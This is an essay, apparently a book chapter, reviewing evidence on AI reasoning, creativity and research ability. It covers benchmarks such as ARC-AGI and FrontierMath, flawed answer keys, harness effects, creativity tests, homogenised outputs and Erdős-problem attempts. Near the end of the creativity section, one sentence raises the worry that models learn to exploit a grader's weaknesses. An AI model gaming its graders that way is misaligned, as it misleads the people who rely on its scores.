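Zhang and colleagues found a similar dependence on surface details. They kept the structure of problems the same and changed the setting, for instance from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning extended the model's skill to the new setting only if at least 1% of the pretraining data involved that setting. With 0.1%, the skill did not transfer.

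A harder version of the same test changes true statements into false ones. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, lists April 2026 results for ARXIV_FALSE, which uses false claims modelled on recent research papers. GPT-5.4 scored 37% on the March set and its successor, GPT-5.5, scored 74%. Leading models now catch most of these false claims, though GPT-5.5 still missed about a quarter.

Testing models on new problems avoids the need to alter old ones. *MathArena* (2025) describes a project that tests models on mathematics contests as soon as the organisers release them, before the answers can enter any training data. It found strong signs that models had already seen the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek's 77.9% may therefore be too high, but prior exposure can't easily explain the whole gain, because V3 Base had the same pretraining and scored 15.6%. Results on later contests are less likely to reflect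 prior exposure. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists a perfect score for Claude Opus 4.8 on the 2026 AIME.

### Puzzles of rising difficulty

Another test design uses a puzzle with one adjustable setting for difficulty and a program that checks every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 63 for six disks, 255 for eight and 32,767 for fifteen.

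*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study from Apple, found that reasoning models' accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The models also wrote shorter chains of thought when a puzzle was too hard for them. The study treated these results as evidence of a limit in the models' reasoning.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that listing thousands of Tower of Hanoi moves tests the ability to produce long output rather than the ability to reason. When its authors asked for a short program that prints the solution, several of the same models handled 15 disks with very high accuracy. They called this result preliminary. It is also weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems, because the standard program for the puzzle is in many textbooks and a model may remember it. The comment's stronger point is that the number of moves is a poor measure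 of difficulty. Each move in this puzzle follows from a simple rule, whereas a much shorter planning problem may require a choice among many options at every step.

Apple's researchers replied that the models failed long before they reached their output limits. In the eight-disk puzzle, the first wrong move came at around move 40. Accumulated errors explain part of the collapse. A model that errs once in 200 moves would finish seven disks 53% of the time, eight disks 28% of the time and ten disks less than 1% of the time. But if the error rate were constant, models that could complete all 63 moves for six disks should not usually fail by move 40 with eight, so something about the larger puzzle made each move less reliable.

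*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated two of the puzzles from Apple's study. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still stumbled at around eight disks, even when allowed to solve the puzzle in stages, so that failure was real for models of that date. Execution has since improved, as GPT-5's long runs of correct additions showed. In the River Crossing puzzle, some of Apple's versions had no solution, and models succeeded on solvable versions with more than 100 pairs of travellers. The most dramatic failure in Apple's study was therefore caused by a fault in the test.

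### Unfamiliar tasks

The ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, use tasks that nobody can prepare for individually. In ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule. The rules require only basic ideas such as objects and counting, which controls for specialist knowledge. Keeping the main test tasks off the internet limits contamination.

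Fluent models did very badly on these tasks for years. GPT-3 scored zero on ARC-AGI-1, and larger models without reasoning training improved only slightly. New models without that training still performed poorly in March 2026. Reasoning models now score about 98%.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to win. The foundation that runs the tests tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game. The best model at launch scored about 0.5%. Soon afterwards GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July Claude Opus 5 reached 30%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions.

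ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares how many actions people and the model needed to complete game levels. With software that let it keep its earlier reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in a compact code of its own, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next. This is good evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar rules from little experience. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says solving them does not amount to human-level intelligence.

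### Questions for experts

FrontierMath is at the other extreme, with problems that need deep expertise. Mathematicians wrote them for Epoch AI and kept nearly all unpublished. Each has a definite answer that a program can check and that is very hard to guess. Tiers 1 to 3 range from difficult undergraduate problems to research-level ones, and Tier 4 is harder still. When Epoch introduced the test in November 2024, no model solved more than 2% of the problems.

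Tier 4 followed in July 2025, with a best score of about 5%. Gemini 3 Pro later reached 19%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31%, including four that no earlier model had solved. Mathematicians who read its solutions were mostly positive, though some found the explanations imprecise. By September 2026, Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

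OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, so contamination is harder to rule out for its models than for others. A correct final answer also doesn't guarantee a correct proof, as the dispute over lucky guesses showed.

Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025, covers many more subjects. Experts wrote its 2,500 questions, and the organisers kept only those that leading models of the time got wrong. That filter guaranteed low scores at first, below 10%, so part of the later rise was to be expected. The exam also tests obscure knowledge as much as reasoning.

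| Test | Early score for language models | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, early 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Low single digits (March 2025) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | About 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
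| Humanity's Last Exam | Below 10% (January 2025) | 48.4% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |

These tests rule out different explanations for high scores. Memorised answers might explain a high score on an old contest, but not on games that a model has never seen. Expertise might explain success on FrontierMath, but it does not help with coloured-grid puzzles. Scores rose steeply on both FrontierMath and the grid puzzles, so no single short cut accounts for the improvement.

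### Faulty questions and surrounding software

Some questions have wrong answers in the marking key. In June 2026, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Such errors lower scores, and they matter most near the top of the scale, where a model may lose marks for correct answers.

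SWE-bench, a test of practical programming from 2023, gives a model a real problem report from a software project and checks the repair by running the project's tests. Some faults in the benchmark have made scores too low, and others have made them too high. In 2024 OpenAI had developers review some of the tasks, rejected about two-thirds of those, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek's R1 solved 49% of these.

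In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59% of those, about 82 tasks or a sixth of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct repairs. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks during training, which raises scores. It stopped recommending the benchmark because a gain of a few points could come from that exposure rather than from better programming.

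The largest effect came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. On the day of Astra's release, ARC Prize published results for ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses. The standard harness carries only the model's own written notes from one turn to the next. The other keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
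|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher at its lowest setting with its reasoning preserved than at its highest setting without it. Limited memory therefore explained much of its apparent weakness in reasoning. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the score from that harness is the right one for measuring a trend. The higher score, with reasoning preserved, is a better guide to what the system can do, since users can run it that way.

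Other people had already shown how much software could raise scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a system called Tycho, submitted in July 2026, that scored 100% on the public demonstration games for about $3,000. Tycho keeps one long conversation per game and builds a small program that simulates the rules. ARC Prize does not verify these entries, and anyone can practise on the public games, so Tycho's score is not comparable with Astra's.

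### Uneven ability

Models that solve hard problems can still fail at much easier ones, whereas a person who solves olympiad problems can nearly always do primary-school arithmetic. GPT-5.2 made mistakes on a contest for third and fourth graders, and Tenenbaum notes that OpenAI's first reasoning model matched the top 0.1% of American high-school students on the AIME but could not play noughts and crosses successfully.

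*M3Kang* (2026) compares models with more than 68,000 students who took the 2024 Kangaroo mathematics contest in Catalonia. One model, Kimi-Thinking-2506, ranked above 94% of students on the upper levels but above only 44% on the lower ones. Much of this gap arises because the lower levels contain more picture problems, in which the hard part is seeing what the picture shows. Problems for older students usually describe the picture in the text, and the hard part is the abstract reasoning that follows.

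*BabyVision* (2026) tested vision more directly, with tasks such as finding the piece that fits a gap in a pattern. Leading models struggled with tasks that young children find easy. People compare the shapes directly, whereas the models seem to turn them into rough verbal descriptions and lose the exact curve or edge that matters. *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), which uses problems from primary schools, found that the performance of even the 15 best models varied widely by type of problem. They were best at continuing a sequence and weaker at following a shape through several changes.

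Newer models show less of this unevenness, at least in contests for teenagers. In Doroshenko's June 2026 figures, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100% on the Kangaroo levels for grades 11 and 12, and 96.7% on those for grades 7 and 8. It still did better on the older students' problems, the reverse of what one would expect from a person, but the gap is small. These results don't show whether the gap is also small for the youngest children's problems, which rely most on pictures.

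Within contest mathematics, models still do worse on harder problems. Epoch AI rated problems from several contests on a single difficulty scale and found that public models solved over 95% of those rated up to 5. GPT-5, released in August 2025, solved just over two-thirds of those rated 6 to 7. In text-based mathematics, models fail on roughly the problems that people find hard. Their failures on problems that people find easy come mainly from other areas.

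### Which predictions failed

Several predictions that machines would not soon reason well have proved wrong. When FrontierMath appeared, the mathematician Terence Tao expected its hardest problems to resist AI for at least several years. The harder Tier 4 resisted AI for 14 months. ARC Prize expected AI to need far more trial and error than people to win an unfamiliar game, but acknowledged in September 2026 that Astra did not. Chomsky and his co-authors held that programs of this kind cannot work out what is not the case. That is hard to reconcile with a program catching three-quarters of a set of false mathematical claims, unless "explanation" means something that no test of behaviour could detect.

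Forecasts of general reasoning have also done poorly. Elon Musk's two-year estimate, which Kurzweil cited, expired in mid-2026. A few months earlier, leading models were failing at picture puzzles for small children. People who expected fluency alone to produce reasoning were wrong about the cause as well as the date, since scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely changed until developers started rewarding models for correct answers.

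A forecast limited to problems with checkable answers would have been much more accurate. Anyone who predicted in late 2024 that models would master contest mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles within two years was right. Every test on which scores rose steeply has an answer key, a set of test cases or a winning position, and training relies on the same kind of check.

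## Tests of creativity

Few creative tasks have correct answers to grade against, so researchers either score something they can count, such as how unusual a list of ideas is, or ask people to judge the work. The countable measures mostly capture how new the ideas are and leave out how valuable they are.

### Unusual uses and unrelated words

The Alternate Uses Task asks for new uses for a common object. Using a brick as a paperweight, for example, earns more credit than using it to build a house. Raters or a program score the answers on their number, the range of categories they cover, their originality and sometimes their detail. Test-takers don't have to choose their best idea, improve it or try it out. People who give more answers also tend to get higher originality scores, which may favour a chatbot that can list 100 uses in seconds.

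The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program looks up a vector for each word, which is a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. It then measures how similar two words are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, v and w:

similarity = (v · w)/(|v| × |w|)

score = 100 − 100 × (average similarity over all pairs of words)

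Real word vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an illustration. Suppose "dog" is (4, 3), "cat" is (3, 4) and "algebra" is (3, −4), so each vector has length 5.

- Dog and cat: (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96
- Dog and algebra: (12 − 12)/25 = 0
- Cat and algebra: (9 − 16)/25 = −0.28

The average is 0.227, so this list scores 77.3. A full list of ten words has 45 pairs, so one careless pair has little effect on the score. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 80.9 for its largest pool of people, which corresponds to an average similarity of 0.19. Including both "dog" and "cat" in such a list, with the similarity given above, would lower the score by less than two points.

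The score doesn't measure whether the words are useful. To test whether a high score indicates creativity, *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) compared models with two uncreative programs, one that draws words at random from a dictionary-like database and one that exploits how the test works. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the task has no convergent part, in which someone narrows many possibilities down to the one that fits best.

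Divergent thinking only modestly predicts creativity, even among people. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) cites an analysis of many earlier studies that found a correlation of 0.27 between divergent thinking and other measures related to creativity, which accounts for about 7% of the variation between people.

### Which people the models beat

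Early results made GPT-4 look exceptional. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that it beat 96% of people on the word task. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024) compared it with 151 people on the word task, the uses task and a third task about the consequences of imaginary events, and GPT-4 scored higher on all three. On the word task, GPT-4 averaged 84.6 and the people averaged 77.0, a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations of the human scores.

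That gap depends heavily on which people GPT-4 is compared with. Zhuo and colleagues' average of 80.9 comes from 26,585 people in 159 countries, and GPT-4's 84.6 is less than 0.6 standard deviations above it. If scores follow a normal distribution, GPT-4 scored higher than about 89% of the smaller group but only 71% of the larger one.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of this research, adds two reasons for caution. Hubert and colleagues had GPT-4 list many uses for an object, then cut the list to match the number each person gave, so the model had searched more widely than the people. The tests are also older than the models, so the models' training data may include them.

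*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, compared models released between January 2023 and June 2025 with 100,000 people on the word task. Several models scored higher than the average person, but none scored higher than the average for the more creative half of people. If scores are normally distributed, that average is higher than about 79% of all people's scores.

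Other comparisons were less favourable to the models. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* found machines no more creative than people on average, with people further ahead among the very highest scores. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) describes the findings in this field as contradictory and gives differences in method as the likely reason. In most of these findings, a good model does about as well as an ordinary person or somewhat better, but the most creative people outperform it.

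### Scores from one generation to the next

For a forecast, the change between model generations matters more than any single comparison. Haase and colleagues tested 14 models in February and March 2025 and compared their results with earlier ones. The table shows the average percentile among people for some of these models. For the second column, the instructions for the word task did not name the test.

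| Model | Word task, test named | Word task, test not named | Alternate uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | 37 | 78 |
| GPT-4.5 | 75 | 71 | 69 |
| o3-mini | 36 | 27 | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 49 | 69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82 | 75 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 | 82 | 79 | 71 |
| DeepSeek R1 (70 billion parameters) | 46 | 39 | 68 |

A 2023 study placed GPT-4 at the 83rd percentile on the word task. Two years later, the best models did no better, and GPT-4o, which Haase and colleagues treat as GPT-4's successor, did far worse. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found a similar decline from GPT-4 to GPT-4-turbo, and suggest that making the model cheaper to run may have made its answers more repetitive.

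The two tests also rank the models differently. GPT-4o and o3-mini were the best of the 14 models on alternate uses and among the worst on unrelated words. If both tests measured one underlying ability, the rankings should be similar. Naming the test in the instructions raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the 49th percentile to the 78th, possibly because the name indicated what kind of answer scores well.

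On the uses task, every model beat the average person, but only 3 of 1,061 responses (0.28%) reached the top tenth of human scores. Haase and colleagues found no significant improvement here either, but their test was weak because it covered only five objects. Average originality rose from 3.22 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 3.67 for the 2025 models, a large difference relative to the spread of scores (d = 1.41) that narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence for stagnation is therefore stronger on the word task than on the uses task.

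More recent models have not changed this picture much. In October 2026 Zhuo and colleagues reported word-task results for 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each of which took the test 700 times. They fitted a curve that relates score to model size and allows for differences between companies. For OpenAI's models it is

score = 66.8 + 11.37x − 2.87x²

where x is the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters in billions.

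| Parameters | Fitted score | Gain from tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 66.8 | – |
| 10 billion | 75.3 | +8.5 |
| 100 billion | 78.1 | +2.8 |
| 1 trillion | 75.1 | −3.0 |

The final decline is weak evidence that huge models are less creative. A curve of this form has to turn down somewhere, and the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models are outsiders' estimates. The flattening is better supported, since it remained when the researchers excluded those companies' models. The same flattening appeared when models wrote plot summaries for 250 films, but the films were real, so a model could have recalled a plot instead of inventing one.

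### Fiction with and without extra training

Judging whole pieces of writing comes closer to what people mean by creativity. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared three chatbots, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with writers trained in leading American creative-writing programmes. Each followed detailed instructions about content to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Readers then saw one human and one AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one and the one closer to the author's style.

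In the first condition, the chatbots received instructions and examples. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for each of 30 authors by training it further on that author's complete works. The 28 expert readers had the same training as the writers, and the 516 general readers had been to college.

The study reports odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and higher values favour AI. These ratios compare the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one, which makes preferences look larger than they are. The table converts them into the share of choices that went to AI.

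| Readers | AI passages | Better written | Closer in style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Prompted | 27% (odds ratio 0.13) | 29% (0.16) |
| General readers | Prompted | 57% (1.82) | 51% (1.06) |
| Experts | Fine-tuned | 58% (1.87) | 74% (8.16) |
| General readers | Fine-tuned | 70% (5.42) | 80% (16.65) |

Experts strongly preferred human prose to an ordinary chatbot's, but slightly preferred a fine-tuned model's prose to the human prose. Fine-tuning and running the model cost a median of $81 per author. This modest extra training removed much of the flat, clichéd style of chatbots, so that style is not a fixed limit of language models. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the ordinary chatbot's passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned model's.

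But a 450-word passage doesn't require a plot that holds together for 300 pages. The researchers also gave the models the content and a famous author's style to imitate, so the models did not have to devise either. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues cite an earlier test that scored complete short stories against a list of criteria for creative writing. Models' stories met those criteria three to ten times less often than professionals' stories did.

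Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues scored poems with an automatic measure of how far apart the ideas in a text are, without using expert readers. Human haikus scored higher than those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This may be partly because the human poets strayed more from the nature imagery that haikus traditionally require, which could raise a poem's score.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes interviews with writers who learned that they had preferred passages written by fine-tuned AI. Many then came to value writing for the author's intention and the experience of making it. On that view, a blind comparison could not show that a machine is creative, because readers see only the text.

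### Research ideas before and after the work

Scientists can find out whether an idea is good by carrying it out. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University, experts rated research ideas about language technology without knowing whether a person or an AI system had proposed them. They rated the AI ideas as more novel. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) explains that the system looked up existing papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

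Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers to each carry out a randomly assigned idea. Nineteen got an idea from a human expert and 24 got one from the AI system, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and wrote short papers. They could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the central method. Another 58 experts reviewed the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

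| Average rating out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, the AI ones were rated higher than the human ones on every measure. Once they had been tried, the AI ideas' ratings fell significantly more, and they lost their lead. With only 43 projects, the final differences could be due to chance, so they do not show that the human ideas were better.

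Before the experiments, reviewers could only guess whether a method would work. Afterwards they had results and held the ideas to a stricter standard. Why ratings for novelty should also fall is less obvious, since running an experiment doesn't change how original an idea is. Perhaps a full paper makes it easier to recognise that a proposal resembles earlier work.

For most measures, the first ratings barely predicted the later ones. Expert opinion of an untested idea is therefore a poor guide to its value, whoever proposed it. Studies that stop at the rating stage, including those that use language models as judges, are weaker evidence for the same reason. The experiment is also weak evidence about current systems, because it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and nobody has repeated it on this scale with a 2026 model.

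### Good answers that are all alike

A test that scores one answer at a time cannot detect repetition across answers. When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo the word task repeatedly, it included "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists. GPT-4, which scored much better, included "microscope" in 70%. The most common word among people was "car", which appeared in 1.4% of lists. A single person taking the test 500 times would repeat words too, so this is not an entirely fair comparison between the model and an individual. It better represents what happens when a very large number of people consult the same chatbot.

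AI help can benefit individual writers while making their work as a group less varied. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment, published by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in 2024, in which some writers could use ideas from an AI system. Judges found their stories more creative and better written than stories by people working alone, but the assisted stories were also more like one another.

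Different companies' models give similar answers as well. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, then had more than 70 models answer 100 of them 50 times each. They turned the answers into vectors and compared them by cosine, much as in the word task. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

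Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang and colleagues lacked a suitable baseline for these numbers. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, but this is a poor baseline because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs that answered the same request with clearly different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of them also exceeded 0.8. The original answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remained after this correction.

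They also repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 newer models. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, and the rest used pickpockets, glaciers, candles and other images. The answers were concentrated on one idea, with many rare alternatives, rather than split between two. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so the studies cannot show how much more repetitive the models are than people.

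To look for a change over time, Patel and colleagues gave the uses task and Jiang and colleagues' 100 everyday requests to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They measured the distance between answers from different companies' models as 1 minus the cosine similarity. On the uses task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the everyday requests, it fell only from 0.34 to just above 0.32.

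The decline appeared in all 1,000 random selections of models. It shows that answers are becoming more alike, but not that each has become less creative, since more models could be finding the same good ideas. The researchers also treated each list of uses as one text, so a shared layout or a change in length might account for part of the trend.

### How preferences can narrow the range

One explanation is that developers train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. They first train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. They then train the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

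In the usual mathematical description, if one answer scores r points more than another, the share of people who prefer it is 1/(1 + e^(−r)). The ideal result of the training is

new probability = old probability × e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a model starts with ten metaphors for time and uses each 10% of the time. If 73% of people prefer the river to any of the others, the river scores one point more. With β at 1, the river's share rises to 23%. With β at 0.25, its weight grows by a factor of e^4, or about 55, and its share becomes 55/(55 + 9), or 86%. A moderate majority preference has become an almost uniform habit, and the 27% of people who would have liked something else rarely see it.

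Real training only approximates this ideal, but the example shows how variety can disappear without anyone wanting it to. If companies use raters with similar tastes, their models will also converge on similar answers. Jiang and colleagues mention other possible causes: shared training data and training on text written by other models. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that preference training may contribute to the flattening they found, but did not test this.

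Several methods bring back some variety:

- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes less likely words more probable, increased GPT-4's average on the word task to 85.6, higher than 72% of people, and reduced repetition. Pushed too far, it tends to make text incoherent.
- Min-p sampling lets a model choose from a wider range of words when it is less certain. Jiang and colleagues found that it reduced extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8.
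- Changing the instructions reliably increased variety in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments. This makes sense if the rare metaphors are already within the model's reach. Patel and colleagues cite other work in which instructions alone did not prevent sameness.
- Altering the model's internal connection strengths is the approach of *CreativityNeuro* (2026), which found settings that significantly improved word-task scores for six models.

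Researchers mostly judge these methods by how much the answers differ from one another, and an answer can be unusual because it is bad. The evidence of quality is better for fine-tuning on a single author's books, since expert readers preferred the results. But this fine-tuning replaces one uniform style with another, and it depends on books the author has already written.

### Creativity and the reasoning trend

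Creativity scores have not followed the trend in reasoning. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the time horizon measured by METR rose from 3.5 minutes to an hour. On the word task, GPT-4 scored at the 83rd percentile and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the 82nd. Later results from Zhuo and colleagues show no sign of a surge since then.

Percentiles stop at 100, but scores had plenty of room to rise above 82. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* mentions earlier work that found improvement over time. That earlier work and the rise in originality on the uses task mean there may be slow progress that these tests measure badly, but neither suggests progress anywhere near as fast as the growth in time horizons.

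Training on checkable answers may have reduced divergent thinking. DeepSeek made its 70-billion-parameter R1 by training Llama 3.3 on examples of reasoning from the full R1. On the word task, Llama 3.3 scored at the 82nd percentile and the retrained model scored at the 46th, but the two scored almost the same on alternate uses. This is weak evidence because it comes from one pair of models and the retraining changed more than reasoning.

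The simplest explanation for the lag is that developers can train models against an automatic check in mathematics but have no such check for creativity. If so, creativity will improve quickly once somebody builds a good enough one. There are two main proposals for how to do this.

The first is a learned judge, a model trained to predict what people would think of a piece of work. How well it can work depends on how much people agree. Statisticians measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, kappa for writing quality was 0.41 among experts reading prompted passages and 0.67 for fine-tuned ones, but only about 0.1 among general readers. Experts therefore agree enough for a model to learn something from their judgments, while a model trained on general readers' judgments would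 have much less to learn from.

Existing AI judges have trouble assessing creativity. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 opinions on each of many answers and found that AI judges matched human ratings less well where people's tastes differed. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites work in which reviews written by language models paid too little attention to novelty and too much to technical validity. DeepSeek's worry that models learn to exploit a grader's weaknesses also applies, since a judge of originality would probably be easier to fool than a judge of arithmetic.

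The second proposal is to generate many ideas and test them. Haase and colleagues found that 0.28% of responses on the uses task reached the top tenth of human scores. If each response independently had that chance, a set of 1,000 would include at least one response that good 94% of the time. Repetition among the responses lowers the odds, and someone still has to recognise the good one. Si and colleagues' results suggest that reading the ideas is not enough to identify it, even for experts.

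Running an experiment can settle whether an idea works. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists among the open problems a loop in which experimental results feed into the next round of ideas. Such a loop would suit software research, where an experiment may take only hours and needs no laboratory. The nearest equivalent for fiction is to publish a book and wait for readers to respond. The counter-argument is therefore strongest in fields that already come closest to having an answer key, and rapid progress there would not imply rapid progress in literature.

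### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests measure combination, the first of Boden's three kinds of creativity. Finding a new use for a brick connects two things that people rarely think of together. The word task is simpler because it rewards distance between ideas without requiring a connection. Writing a new passage in the manner of Salman Rushdie explores an existing style, which is Boden's second kind. Fine-tuned models do this well. Research proposals can involve both kinds, although Si and colleagues chose the seven topics and limited the projects to what someone could finish in three months.

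None of the tests measures her third kind of creativity, changing the rules themselves. A scoring method fixed in advance would treat a changed rule as a mistake or reward it by accident, as may have happened with the haikus that left out nature. Expert judges could do better, but they too might reject work that breaks the conventions they learned. To find out whether new rules are worth having, researchers would need to see whether other people adopt them and make good work with them, which can take years.

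## AI in working research

An open problem has no published answer, so a model that solves one cannot simply have memorised the solution. In mathematics, people or programs can also check the result, which is harder to do with a poem or an untried idea. Research is therefore a better test of original work than most creativity tests. Any feedback of the kind Kurzweil's theory depends on should also appear in research, because AI can speed up its own development only by contributing to that work.

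Announcements of solved problems are weaker evidence than they look. In a 2026 lecture, Tao pointed out that few of the solutions came from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom list his objections in *FrontierMath Erdős*: companies announce successes but not failures, often leave out the cost, and don't show how much mathematicians guided the model. It can also be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

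### Problems chosen in advance

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues problems posed by Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century. In August 2026, aiming to pick the most interesting and difficult, he chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

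A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It works without human help or internet access, but has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. In the main run, each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four solved none.

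Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of Astra's 68 attempts at about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. The two successful attempts together cost $465, so counting only those would understate the cost by a factor of about 40.

They then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, which brought its total to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
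| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's attempts, including the failures, cost more than $220,000. Astra made 172 of these attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures, and all of them failed. If each had had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have been 97%. Astra could solve a few of the problems fairly reliably and had little chance with most of the others.

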